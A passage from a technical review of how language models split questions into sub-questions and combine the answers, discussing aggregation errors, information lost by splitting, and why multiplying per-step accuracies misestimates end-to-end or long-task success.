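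Almost all the sub-questions (96.9%) were valid, and 76 of the 82 split questions had no invalid sub-question. The study therefore places the main difficulty later, in writing the SQL for each part and merging the queries. Its evidence does not separate these two stages well, because nobody graded the solvers' queries individually. A wrong final query may have come from a wrong partial query that the composer merged correctly.

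If merging were the main problem, a stronger composer should help. With Claude Haiku and selective splitting on the schools database, having Claude Sonnet rewrite rejected merges raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.3%, a gain of two questions. On the finance database, the same change did not affect strict accuracy.

### Ranking before or after filtering

One failure in *Rethinking Decomposition* clearly arose in the merging stage. The question asks for the 15 states with the most bridges, together with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The composer should have ranked each state against all the others, but it cut the list to 15 states before ranking them.

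The effect is easier to see with five invented states and a question about the top three. Rank 1 means the oldest bridges.

| State | Number of bridges | Average age in years | Rank among all five | Rank among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 40,000 | 38 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 30,000 | 52 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 8,000 | 60 | 1 | Not ranked |
| E | 5,000 | 55 | 2 | Not ranked |

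The correct ranks for states A, B and C are 4, 5 and 3, but the faulty query returns 2, 3 and 1. It returns the right states and ages, and its ranks look more natural than the correct ones because they run from 1 to 3 without gaps.

"Find the states with the most bridges" and "Rank the states by average bridge age" are both reasonable sub-questions, but applying the second to the output of the first is an error. In the running example, the model does have to filter first, restricting the list to founders before it picks the northernmost capital. A composer therefore has to work out from the original question which group each operation covers, rather than follow a fixed rule such as "filter first".

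The composer had this problem partly because it merged queries instead of answers. If each sub-question had been run separately on the whole database, the last call would have received a list of the top 15 states and a ranking of all the states. It would then only have had to look up 15 ranks.

### Contradictory sub-answers

A system that runs several chains of sub-questions for the same question will often collect sub-answers that disagree. The simplest response is to take a majority vote over the chains' final answers and discard everything else. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, kept the intermediate steps. Their method works as follows:

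1. A model writes five chains for the question. In each chain, it asks a sub-question, reads a search result, answers, and continues from there.
2. A program puts all the sub-questions and sub-answers from the five chains into one prompt, followed by the original question.
3. A model reads this prompt, writes a short explanation from the facts it considers relevant, and gives a final answer.

One example question is whether Brad Peyton, who directed the earthquake film *San Andreas*, needed to know about seismology. Most of the reasoning chains ended in "No", but together they contained the facts that Peyton is a film director, that the film is about an earthquake, and that seismology is the study of earthquakes. The final model call combined these facts and correctly answered "Yes".

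The prompt also includes a solved example in which the facts conflict. The question is whether the composer Robert Broderip lived in London all his life and wrote much of his music early in the nineteenth century. One sub-answer dates Broderip to the nineteenth century and another dates the music to the late eighteenth. The example's final answer leaves out the dates and rejects the claim because Broderip lived in Bristol. That is enough to make the claim false, so the contradiction doesn't affect the answer and doesn't have to be settled.

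With code-davinci-002, this method beat a vote over the same five chains on all seven datasets, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where most of it came from adding a separate last call to read the reasoning, rather than from comparing chains. A single chain scored 50.2, a last call that read only that chain scored 56.4, and one that read all five scored 57.0. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose steps are not stated, the corresponding scores were 69.3, 70.0 and 73.6, so the extra chains mattered more.

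The last call also combined facts less often than the Peyton example suggests. On StrategyQA, about 20% of explanations drew on more than one chain. When Yoran and colleagues read 50 of these, only about 10% were better than the best single chain. The others mostly paraphrased one chain.

They then sorted 700 of the method's errors by hand, 100 from each dataset. Contradictory facts contributed to 4% to 24% of errors, depending on the dataset. In 8% to 20%, the model wrote a wrong explanation even though the prompt contained a correct one. In up to 40%, the model wrote a correct explanation but then gave a wrong answer. An error could fall into more than one of these groups. Between 6% and 39% of the supposed errors were acceptable answers scored as wrong because the question was ambiguous or the gold answer was outdated or incorrect.

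Newer systems also have trouble choosing among several attempts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines cases in which at least one of eight attempts was correct but the model that combined them gave a wrong answer. In 13 of 19 such cases from a very hard exam, the model erred because it misread or ignored correct evidence. A plausible wrong attempt misled it in only two. The sample is small and comes from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, but it suggests that detecting contradictions would not be enough to prevent these errors.

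### Replacing the last call with a last sub-question

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Better Decomposition, Free Aggregation*, argue that a separate aggregation call concentrates the errors of earlier steps. Their system, Syfer, omits this call. Instead, they train the decomposer to end each plan with a sub-question that restates the whole original question once the program has filled in its placeholders. Syfer searches for evidence on this last sub-question, answers it like any other, and returns that answer.

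In the running example, the last sub-question could be "Which founding member of the European Union has {answer_3} as its capital?", where {answer_3} is Berlin. This asks for a country, so the answer is less likely to have the wrong type.

The system also compares the filled-in sub-question with the original. It turns both into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely their directions match. If the similarity is below 0.8, the system translates the question into English, splits it again and merges the two plans. This check can catch a last sub-question that has drifted to another topic. It is probably worse at catching small changes, since replacing "northernmost" with "southernmost" leaves a very similar sentence.

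Syfer averaged an F1 score of 38.8 on MuSiQue across nine languages, compared with 29.9 for the best earlier system that splits questions. It did worse in French, with 19.9 against 31.6. The two systems also differ in how they train the decomposer and when they translate, so these scores do not show how much the missing aggregation call contributed.

Yoran and colleagues improved accuracy by adding a separate final model call, while Wang and colleagues removed that call from their method and still did better than earlier systems. These results are compatible because the last step in both methods uses the full content of the original question, which makes the model less likely to overlook one of the question's conditions.

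### How often the last stage is at fault

A model given the correct evidence can still combine it incorrectly. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions that each combine up to four facts. In one condition, the model received all the gold passages at once and nothing else. In another, it searched step by step and revised its working answer along the way. Step-by-step search did better, by up to 25.6 points.

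Prompt length is unlikely to explain this, because the gold passages for a four-fact question total only about 750 tokens. The models often failed to combine the facts even when a short prompt contained all of them. However, the step-by-step runs had other advantages, such as more calls and more chances to correct an early mistake.

Two systems for answering questions from stored knowledge have published counts of where their errors arise, and in both the last stage comes first. Zai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoH*, describe a system that splits a question, answers each part from a network of linked facts, and then writes the final answer. They attribute 43% of its errors to the final stage and 33% to planning. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FARSIQA*, describe a system for questions in Persian about Islam. A language model sorted 122 of its poor answers by cause, and people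 checked every label:

| Stage at fault in FARSIQA | Share of 122 poor answers |
|---|---|
| Writing the final answer | 54.9% |
| Searching | 27.9% |
| Splitting the question | 9.0% |
| Filtering the evidence | 5.7% |
| Judging whether the evidence is sufficient | 2.5% |

The two figures for the last stage measure different things. PRoH answers each sub-question first, so its last stage mainly combines finished answers and picks the best of several candidates. FARSIQA uses its sub-questions only to search. In its last call, the model reads the documents, extracts the facts and combines them, so the 54.9% includes mistakes that would count as wrong sub-answers in a system like PRoH. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli also include in this figure cases where the model misunderstood the question or relied on a wrong document when the right one was present.

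Assigning an error to one stage can be a matter of judgement. One PRoH question asks for a condition that involves heart damage and often requires beta-blockers and another kind of drug. The gold answer is myocardial infarction, a heart attack. The first sub-answer was organ damage caused by high blood pressure, a broader condition, and the second listed its common treatments without beta-blockers. The last call kept the broader condition and wrongly included beta-blockers among the treatments mentioned. Zai and colleagues class this as an error in the reasoning stage, where the first wrong sub-answer appeared. But the last call also missed that the listed treatments lacked the beta-blockers in the original question, which could have exposed the mistake.

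A stage's share of errors also depends on how often the other stages fail, so it does not measure that stage's own failure rate. If a better search engine halved FARSIQA's search errors and changed nothing else, the last stage's share would rise from 55% to 64%. Error counts from one system therefore help its developers decide what to improve, but they do not show that aggregation is the weakest stage in general. PRoH's figures are even harder to generalise, because the paper does not give the number of errors examined and the system's main model was GPT-4o mini, a small model.

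### Information that splitting destroys

Sometimes every sub-answer is correct and even a perfect aggregator would fail, because the sub-answers leave out something the final answer depends on. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate this from other errors. They study long documents that a program cuts into chunks. A worker model processes each chunk, and a manager model combines the results. They write the share of the ideal score that the whole system keeps as

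ρ_sys = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

Each factor lies between 0 and 1:

- **ρ_task** is the share that remains if the workers return the best results their instructions allow and the best possible aggregator combines them. What is missing here is task noise.
- **ρ_agg** compares the actual aggregator with the best possible one, when both receive those same ideal results. The shortfall is aggregator noise.
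- **ρ_model** compares the score with the workers' actual results to the score with ideal ones. The shortfall is model noise.

An aggregation failure, as defined above, lowers ρ_agg. A wrong sub-answer lowers ρ_model, and an inadequate set of correct sub-answers lowers ρ_task. Suppose ρ_agg is 0.95 and the other two factors are 0.9 and 0.8. The system then achieves 0.684 of the ideal score. A perfect aggregator would raise this to 0.72 if the other factors stayed the same.

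One of their examples asks for the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose the program cuts the list in two and asks each worker for the second-smallest number in its half:

| First half | Second half | Workers return | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 20 | 7, 9, 15 | 4 and 9 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 20 | 1, 9, 15 | 4 and 9 | 3 |

The workers return the same numbers for both lists, but the correct answers differ, so no manager can be right both times, however capable it is. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager receives 3, 4, 7 and 9 for the first list and 3, 4, 1 and 9 for the second, and can answer both correctly.

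A plan has lost information if two situations would produce identical sub-answers but need different final answers. In the double-counting example, the last call can remove the duplicates when the replies name the countries. With only the replies "two" and "three", the total could be three, four or five, depending on the overlap.

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's scores, out of 100, on four of these tasks. The second column is for the whole text in one call, and the other scores are for chunks of different sizes.

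| Task | Whole text | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 15 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 9 | 47 | 57 | 39 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 56 | 44 | 63 | 41 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 18 | 4 | 7 | 17 |

Splitting helped greatly with the first two tasks, where the model makes mistakes on long inputs and each chunk can be handled almost independently. It hurt with the last task because identifying a character whose name has been removed requires following relationships across many scenes, and a worker with 1,000 tokens receives perhaps one scene. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help, probably because the relevant scenes are far apart.

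The character task is limited evidence because GPT-4o mini also did badly with the whole text, scoring 19, and fell only to 12 with the smallest chunks. The low scores also don't prove that the information couldn't be recovered, since a better aggregator or more detailed notes from the workers might have raised them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can only infer the three factors from how scores change with chunk size.

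They also found that prompts from a planner model gave better results than simple, hand-written ones. They attribute this to less aggregator noise. But the planner also rewrote the workers' instructions, for example by asking for two numbers instead of one, and under their definitions that change reduces task noise.

The framework measures loss as −log ρ, so the losses from the three factors add up. It also yields a proof that the split system does better on long enough texts if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text and the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the losses from splitting and combining grow at most linearly with the length of the text. This is reasonable for looking up values, but may fail for a task that depends on links between many distant passages.

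In question answering, a model can sometimes use its own knowledge to fill in information that the plan has lost. If the last call in the running example receives only the word "Berlin", almost any model can supply "Germany", even though the sub-answer does not state the country. If the same plan were used on a company's private records, with the step returning an office and the question asking for its department, the model would not know the department.

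## Why step accuracy does not give the accuracy of the final answer

A developer who knows how often each step of a plan succeeds still can't calculate how often the final answer will be right. The usual estimate multiplies the step accuracies. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right about 35% of the time, because 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The estimate depends on four premises:

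1. The final answer is right only if every step is right.
2. Errors are independent, so an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely.
3. Every step has the same accuracy, p, however long the plan is.
4. No later step corrects an earlier error.

Under these premises, a plan with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the step at which the success rate drops below a chosen level s:

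H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up

The success rate drops below one half at step 7 if each step is 90% accurate, at step 69 if each is 99% accurate, and at step 693 if each is 99.9% accurate. By this formula, a gain of less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, can let a model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an intuition, and their experiments contradict its assumption that accuracy stays constant from step to step.

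Multiplying the accuracies of the steps gives too low an estimate of the final answer's accuracy if the answer can be right despite a wrong step, if a later call corrects errors, or if errors tend to occur on the same questions. The estimate is too high if steps get harder as the plan gets longer.

### An exact formula and its four cases

One formula needs none of these premises. It sorts questions into those where every sub-answer is right and those where at least one is wrong:

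P(final right) = P(all right) × P(final right | all right) + P(some wrong) × P(final right | some wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a plan has two steps, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 64% of cases. Suppose also that the last call combines correct sub-answers properly 90% of the time, and reaches the right answer by luck or from memory in 15% of the cases where a sub-answer is wrong. End-to-end accuracy is then

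0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.15 = 0.576 + 0.054 = 0.63

Multiplying the two step accuracies gives 0.64, almost the same as the observed accuracy, but only because the cases where the model combines correct sub-answers wrongly are nearly offset by those where it gets a sub-answer wrong and still reaches the right final answer by luck. A close match between pⁿ and the observed accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the premises behind pⁿ hold.

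The same numbers give the share of questions in each combination of right or wrong parts and a right or wrong whole:

| Sub-answers | Final answer | Share of questions | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 57.6% | The last call compares the latitudes and answers "Germany" |
| All right | Wrong | 6.4% | The last call misreads a latitude and answers "the Netherlands" |
| Some wrong | Right | 5.4% | Step 3 puts Rome at 44° instead of 41.90°, but Berlin is still the northernmost |
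| Some wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | Step 2 gives Bonn for Germany, and the answer is "the Netherlands" |

Improving the steps raises end-to-end accuracy less when the system recovers from wrong sub-answers more often. If it recovers 15% of the time, improving both steps from 80% to 90% raises end-to-end accuracy from 63% to 76%. If it recovers 70% of the time, because the last call could get most of the answers right without the sub-answers, the same improvement raises end-to-end accuracy only from 83% to 86%. A developer who looked only at final answers might then not notice that the steps had improved.

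Step accuracy also depends on what counts as a right step. If step 2 wrongly returns Bonn and step 3 gives Bonn's latitude, step 3 is correct for its input, but its output differs from the gold value. The chance that all steps are right is the product of each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were right. The usual estimate wrongly replaces these accuracies with one average, often measured on short tasks or on steps with a mix of right and wrong inputs.

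### Right parts and a wrong whole

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts, and on each fact separately. When a model gave both facts correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This share, which the paper calls the compositionality gap, did not shrink in larger models. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

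Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, ran a similar test in which the model reads the facts instead of remembering them. One question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another gives her position as chief of protocol. The question and the documents could each be in English, French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese. The researchers threw out every question that their models could answer without the full set of documents, so the models probably did not answer the remaining questions from memory.

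Gemma-3-27B, the main model tested, sometimes answered both sub-questions correctly but still got the whole question wrong. These cases made up 18% of its wrong final answers when the questions and documents were all in Chinese, which was the highest share. The share was 14% when they were all in English and 5% to 11% when the languages were mixed.

It would be a mistake to conclude from 40% and 18% that the problem has halved, because the two figures have different denominators. In the invented two-step plan above, three common measures give quite different results:

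| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality gap | Right parts with a wrong whole (6.4%) by all cases with right parts (64%) | 10% |
| Compositional failure ratio | Right parts with a wrong whole (6.4%) by all wrong wholes (37%) | 17% |
| Unfaithfulness ratio | Wrong parts with a right whole (5.4%) by all right wholes (63%) | 9% |

Meng and colleagues use the second and third measures. Their 18% figure can fall because the model makes more errors of other kinds, even if it is no better at combining facts. This may be why the figure was mostly lower with mixed languages, where the model usually did worse overall.

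Both studies also asked the model the whole question directly. They show that a model can know the parts and still get the whole wrong, but they don't measure how well an aggregation call uses the sub-answers it receives. Meng and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a further experiment. They took the cases where the model had answered the sub-questions correctly but not the whole question, had it answer the two sub-questions in order, and then gave it both sub-answers with the original question. The average F1 score on these cases rose from 7.2 to 39.8. Some of this rise was likely because the researchers had picked cases the model had already failed once, but telling the model to think step by step helped less. With an average score of about 40, many final answers were still imperfect even though the sub-answers were mostly right. Similarly, in *Rethinking Decomposition*, nearly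 all the sub-questions were valid, but the final database queries were often wrong.

### Wrong parts and a right whole

The opposite case was more common in the cross-language study. When the question and documents were all in English, Gemma got at least one sub-question wrong in 12% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. For questions in Chinese with at least one document in another language, the share was 39%. In most of these cases, Gemma failed only the first sub-question, which happened in 33% of its correct answers. In the example, this would mean that the model correctly answers "chief of protocol" but gets wrong who played Corliss Archer.

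Luck does not explain well why a model can fail a sub-question and still answer the full question correctly. Meng and colleagues deleted parts of the input and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The document with the first fact accounted for at least a third of the total effect, even when the model had failed the sub-question about that fact. Adding other documents on similar topics also made the model much worse at these questions. The model therefore seems to use the first document even when it cannot state the linking fact if asked.

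Part of the 33% may come from how the answers were scored. The model more often replied in the wrong language when the question was in Arabic, Chinese or Russian and the documents were mixed. "Shirley Temple" in Latin letters might not match a gold answer in Chinese characters, even though the model had found the right person. Such a mismatch would lower the measured accuracy on the first sub-question without affecting the final answer.

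A chain of isolated calls can't use knowledge that the model can't write down. If the first call names the wrong actress, the second call looks up that actress's career. An error on a sub-question can therefore make the final answer wrong even when the model would have answered the full question correctly if asked directly.

Other errors are harmless because the final answer does not depend on them. Suppose the running example asks for six latitudes in six calls, each right 90% of the time. The chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. But only Berlin and Amsterdam are close together, and an error of up to one degree in any of the other four latitudes would leave the order at the top unchanged. If all errors are that small, the chance of a right answer is at least 0.9², or 81%. Small errors often don't affect the answer to a question that asks for a maximum, a yes or no, or a rough total,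 but almost any error changes an exact sum.

### Errors that fall on the same questions

Step accuracies alone only loosely limit how often all the steps are right, because that also depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model answers each question in ten steps, and each step is right on 90% of the questions. If the errors all fall on the same tenth of the questions, the model gets every step right on the other 90%. If each question has exactly one error, the model never gets every step right. In general, if each of n steps has accuracy p, the chance that all of them are right is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative.

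If each step in the two-step plan is right 80% of the time, both steps are right on 60% to 80% of questions, depending on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the model gets the final answer right 90% of the time when both steps are right, and 15% of the time when at least one is wrong. Its end-to-end accuracy can then be between 60% and 75%.

Errors tend to cluster in certain questions because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a set of ten-step questions are about famous places, where each step is 99% accurate, and half are about obscure places, where each step is 81% accurate. Average step accuracy is 90%. The model gets all ten steps right on 90% of the famous half and 12% of the obscure half, which averages to 51%. If every step were 90% accurate, it would get all ten right on only 35% of the questions.

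This mixture can also make a model appear to improve from step to step, even though its chance of getting a step right stays the same within each run. The first step is right 90% of the time. Among runs with no error in the first five steps, the sixth step is right 94% of the time, because most of those runs concern famous places.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows such clustering in tests of AI agents, mainly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss,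 all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

A statistical analysis cited by Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that repeated runs of a task by the same model all had the same result in 83% of METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The analysis compared runs of whole tasks, so it doesn't measure the correlation between steps within a run. But it shows that a model's success depends largely on the task, which would also make the steps of one task succeed or fail together. This dependence also limits how much a developer can gain from voting over repeated attempts at a step.

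### An early experiment with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI tested decomposition on arithmetic problems that GPT-3 could hardly solve directly, with nested brackets such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The solved examples in the direct prompt showed only problems and results, while those in the multistep prompt showed how to rewrite the expression one operation at a time, all within a single call. A problem's depth determines the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence.

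| Depth | Direct | Multistep | Predicted from depth 1 | "Mistakes" | Malformed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | | 33.78% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 44% | 59.28% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 29% | 79.61% | 46.25% |

The predictions treat a depth-1 problem as one unit and multiply the accuracies of the units, so the predicted accuracy at depth 2 is 0.6635². GPT-3 did worse than predicted both times, which suggests that each unit became harder as the nesting grew. EleutherAI gave a similar explanation.

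Format errors may account for much of the shortfall. Malformed replies had the wrong number of steps or a step that a program could not read, often because of unbalanced brackets. If none of them ended in the right answer, 69% of the well-formed replies were right at depth 1, 53% at depth 2 and 32% at depth 3. Multiplication would give 48% at depth 2 and 34% at depth 3, which is fairly close. However, some malformed replies may have been right, because the scoring took whatever value followed the last equals sign.

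At depth 2, multiplying the step accuracies implied by the "mistakes" column does not give GPT-3's accuracy on the problems. EleutherAI defines the column as the proportion of incorrect steps, leaving out malformed replies, which implies that 40.72% of steps were right. Two independent steps with that accuracy would both be right about 17% of the time, but GPT-3 got 39.45% of the problems right.

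The "mistakes" figure probably includes errors carried over from earlier lines. If the model makes one slip in the first line and continues correctly from there, every later line has the wrong value. EleutherAI noticed that a single mistake often carried through to the final answer. At every depth, the figure is also within 3.2 points of the share of wrong final answers, which is what we would expect if most wrong replies went wrong near the start. The figure therefore can't be used as p in pⁿ.

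A second experiment used functions defined in terms of one another. One kind of call listed the values needed, and another combined them. Accuracy was 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1, 2 and 3, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and 0.0% for direct answering.

All five solved examples in the published prompt for the combining step have a wrong intermediate value and a correct final one. The prompt defines f(x) as 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2), so f(5) is 44. One example begins "Given that f(5) = 5" but then computes with 44 and reaches the correct result, 260. Another turns 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 into 35 + 38 but then gives 76, which is the correct sum of 32 and 44.

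A model that imitated these examples would ignore the values passed to it. The prompt for listing the needed values also has errors, such as listing f(3) and f(7) for g(5) when the definition printed above it requires f(6) and f(2). If EleutherAI ran the prompts as printed, the examples may partly explain the low accuracy, so this experiment is poor evidence of how quickly errors build up in a branching plan.

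### Steps that get harder along the way

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates new errors from inherited ones. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that previous total was wrong. The model doesn't have to plan or know any facts.

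All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except the two 4B models, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, because accuracy per turn fell during the run. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

Step accuracy may fall during a conversation because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because language models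 tend to continue a text the way it began, so wrong sums in the history make further wrong sums more likely.

Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as errors were added to it.

With thinking switched on, however, Qwen3 reasoning models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when all were right. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The history also left out their earlier reasoning, and they worked out each turn without referring back to previous answers. Removing the history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too. This suggests that answering each sub-question in an isolated context protects against self-conditioning,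 though it does not correct a wrong value passed to the next call.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than about six steps. If GPT-5's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers is an easy case because the sum can be split into parts and done in any order. The task also requires every step to be right, since nothing in it reveals that the total has gone wrong.

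In the same study, the models were much more accurate at looking up values alone, or at adding alone, than at doing both in sequence. Estimating p by measuring the two operations separately and multiplying the results could therefore overestimate how well a model does them together.

A step can also become harder when the model has more steps to do afterwards. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which were identical. In all four experiments, average accuracy on these shared steps was lower when the problem had twice as many steps. The longer version also had longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for the largest part of the drop, roughly half of it in one of the models. In such a task, the step accuracy p depends on the number of steps n, so there is no single p to raise to the power n. Separate calls with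 short prompts should avoid much of this drop, as long as the program does not paste the whole history into each prompt.

### Corrections and long tasks

The remaining premise is that errors are never corrected. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, model reasoning without this premise. The model holds a belief about the answer and adjusts it after each sub-question. If e is the distance between belief and truth, then

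e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_{k−1} − γ_k ε_k

Here α_k measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well sub-question k targets what is still missing. γ_k is how far the model moves in response to the new evidence, and ε_k is random error in the sub-answer. With γ = 0.5 and no random error, a perfectly aimed sub-question (α = 1) halves the distance to the truth, and a misleading one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. An early error therefore shrinks or grows depending on how well later sub-questions are aimed.

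Jin and colleagues conclude that extra steps first reduce the expected error and then increase it, so there is a best number of steps. But if γ and α are the same at every step, the expected squared error in their formula approaches a fixed level and does not rise again. It rises again only under further conditions, such as sub-questions of varying quality. The model also suits estimates better than names, because answering "the Netherlands" when the correct answer is "Germany" is wrong rather than slightly inaccurate.

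Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, defended the multiplication argument for longer tasks, proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which is close to the predicted ratio given the noise in the data.

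Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part means failing the task, and that agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes. He also warned that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide the true pattern. By 2026 he had concluded that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate, and that the rate falls as a task goes on.

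Zhao argues that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this either. In the example of famous and obscure places above, for instance, the failure rate seems to fall although it is constant for every question. Zhao proves that if success declines gently enough with task length, the same curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs help to separate these possibilities, but only if the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length, and Zhao found a case in his experiments where it was not.

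The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 3-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of 30-minute ones.

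How success rates compare with pⁿ varies by model. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so multiplication predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than multiplication predicts, but its averages do not support this for long tasks. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas 0.763⁴ is only 34%. Averaging each model's own prediction would give somewhat more than 34%, though probably not 50%. The average did not fall further on the longest tasks, where it was 52.1%.

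The argument is least convincing for the newest agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. If a 27-hour task consists of 324 five-minute steps, an agent that got each step right 95% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete about 6 in 100 million such tasks.

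An agent would need to get 99.8% of the steps right to succeed half the time without corrections. But an agent that writes software can run its code, see it fail and try again. If it gets 95% of steps right at first and then finds and repairs 96% of its errors, 99.8% of its steps end up right, and it completes about 52% of the tasks. A long horizon may therefore come from very accurate steps, good repairs or both.

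A model may have fewer chances to notice an error when it answers a set of sub-questions than when it works through one long, connected task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because its tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. Looking up 66 separate facts, as in an average *MoNaCo* question, is closer to the thousand problems. A wrong fact about one item rarely makes the call about the next item fail, so the model usually has no sign that it should go back. If the final answer needs every fact, multiplying the step accuracies is therefore likely to estimate its accuracy better than it would for METR's long tasks.

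## Whether splitting beats asking the question directly

Splitting a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. The net effect of splitting is the number of errors it corrects minus the number it introduces, usually divided by the number of questions. To count both, one has to ask every question both ways and compare the answers:

| | Split answer right | Split answer wrong |
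|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | No change | Error introduced |
| Direct answer wrong | Error corrected | No change |

In the running example, splitting corrects an error if the model answers "Denmark" when asked directly and "Germany" through sub-questions. It introduces an error if the direct answer is "Germany" but the split answer is "the Netherlands" because step 2 returned Bonn.

The difference in accuracy between splitting questions and asking them directly shows only the net effect, so it is more informative to count both the errors that splitting corrects and the errors it introduces. A gain of two points on 100 questions could mean two errors corrected and none introduced, or 22 corrected and 20 introduced. In the second case, a system that knew which questions to split could gain up to 22 points. Counting only the corrected errors would be misleading, because anything that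 changes a model's answers will correct some errors. Even asking the same question directly a second time can correct some if the model's replies vary.

### An early case with images

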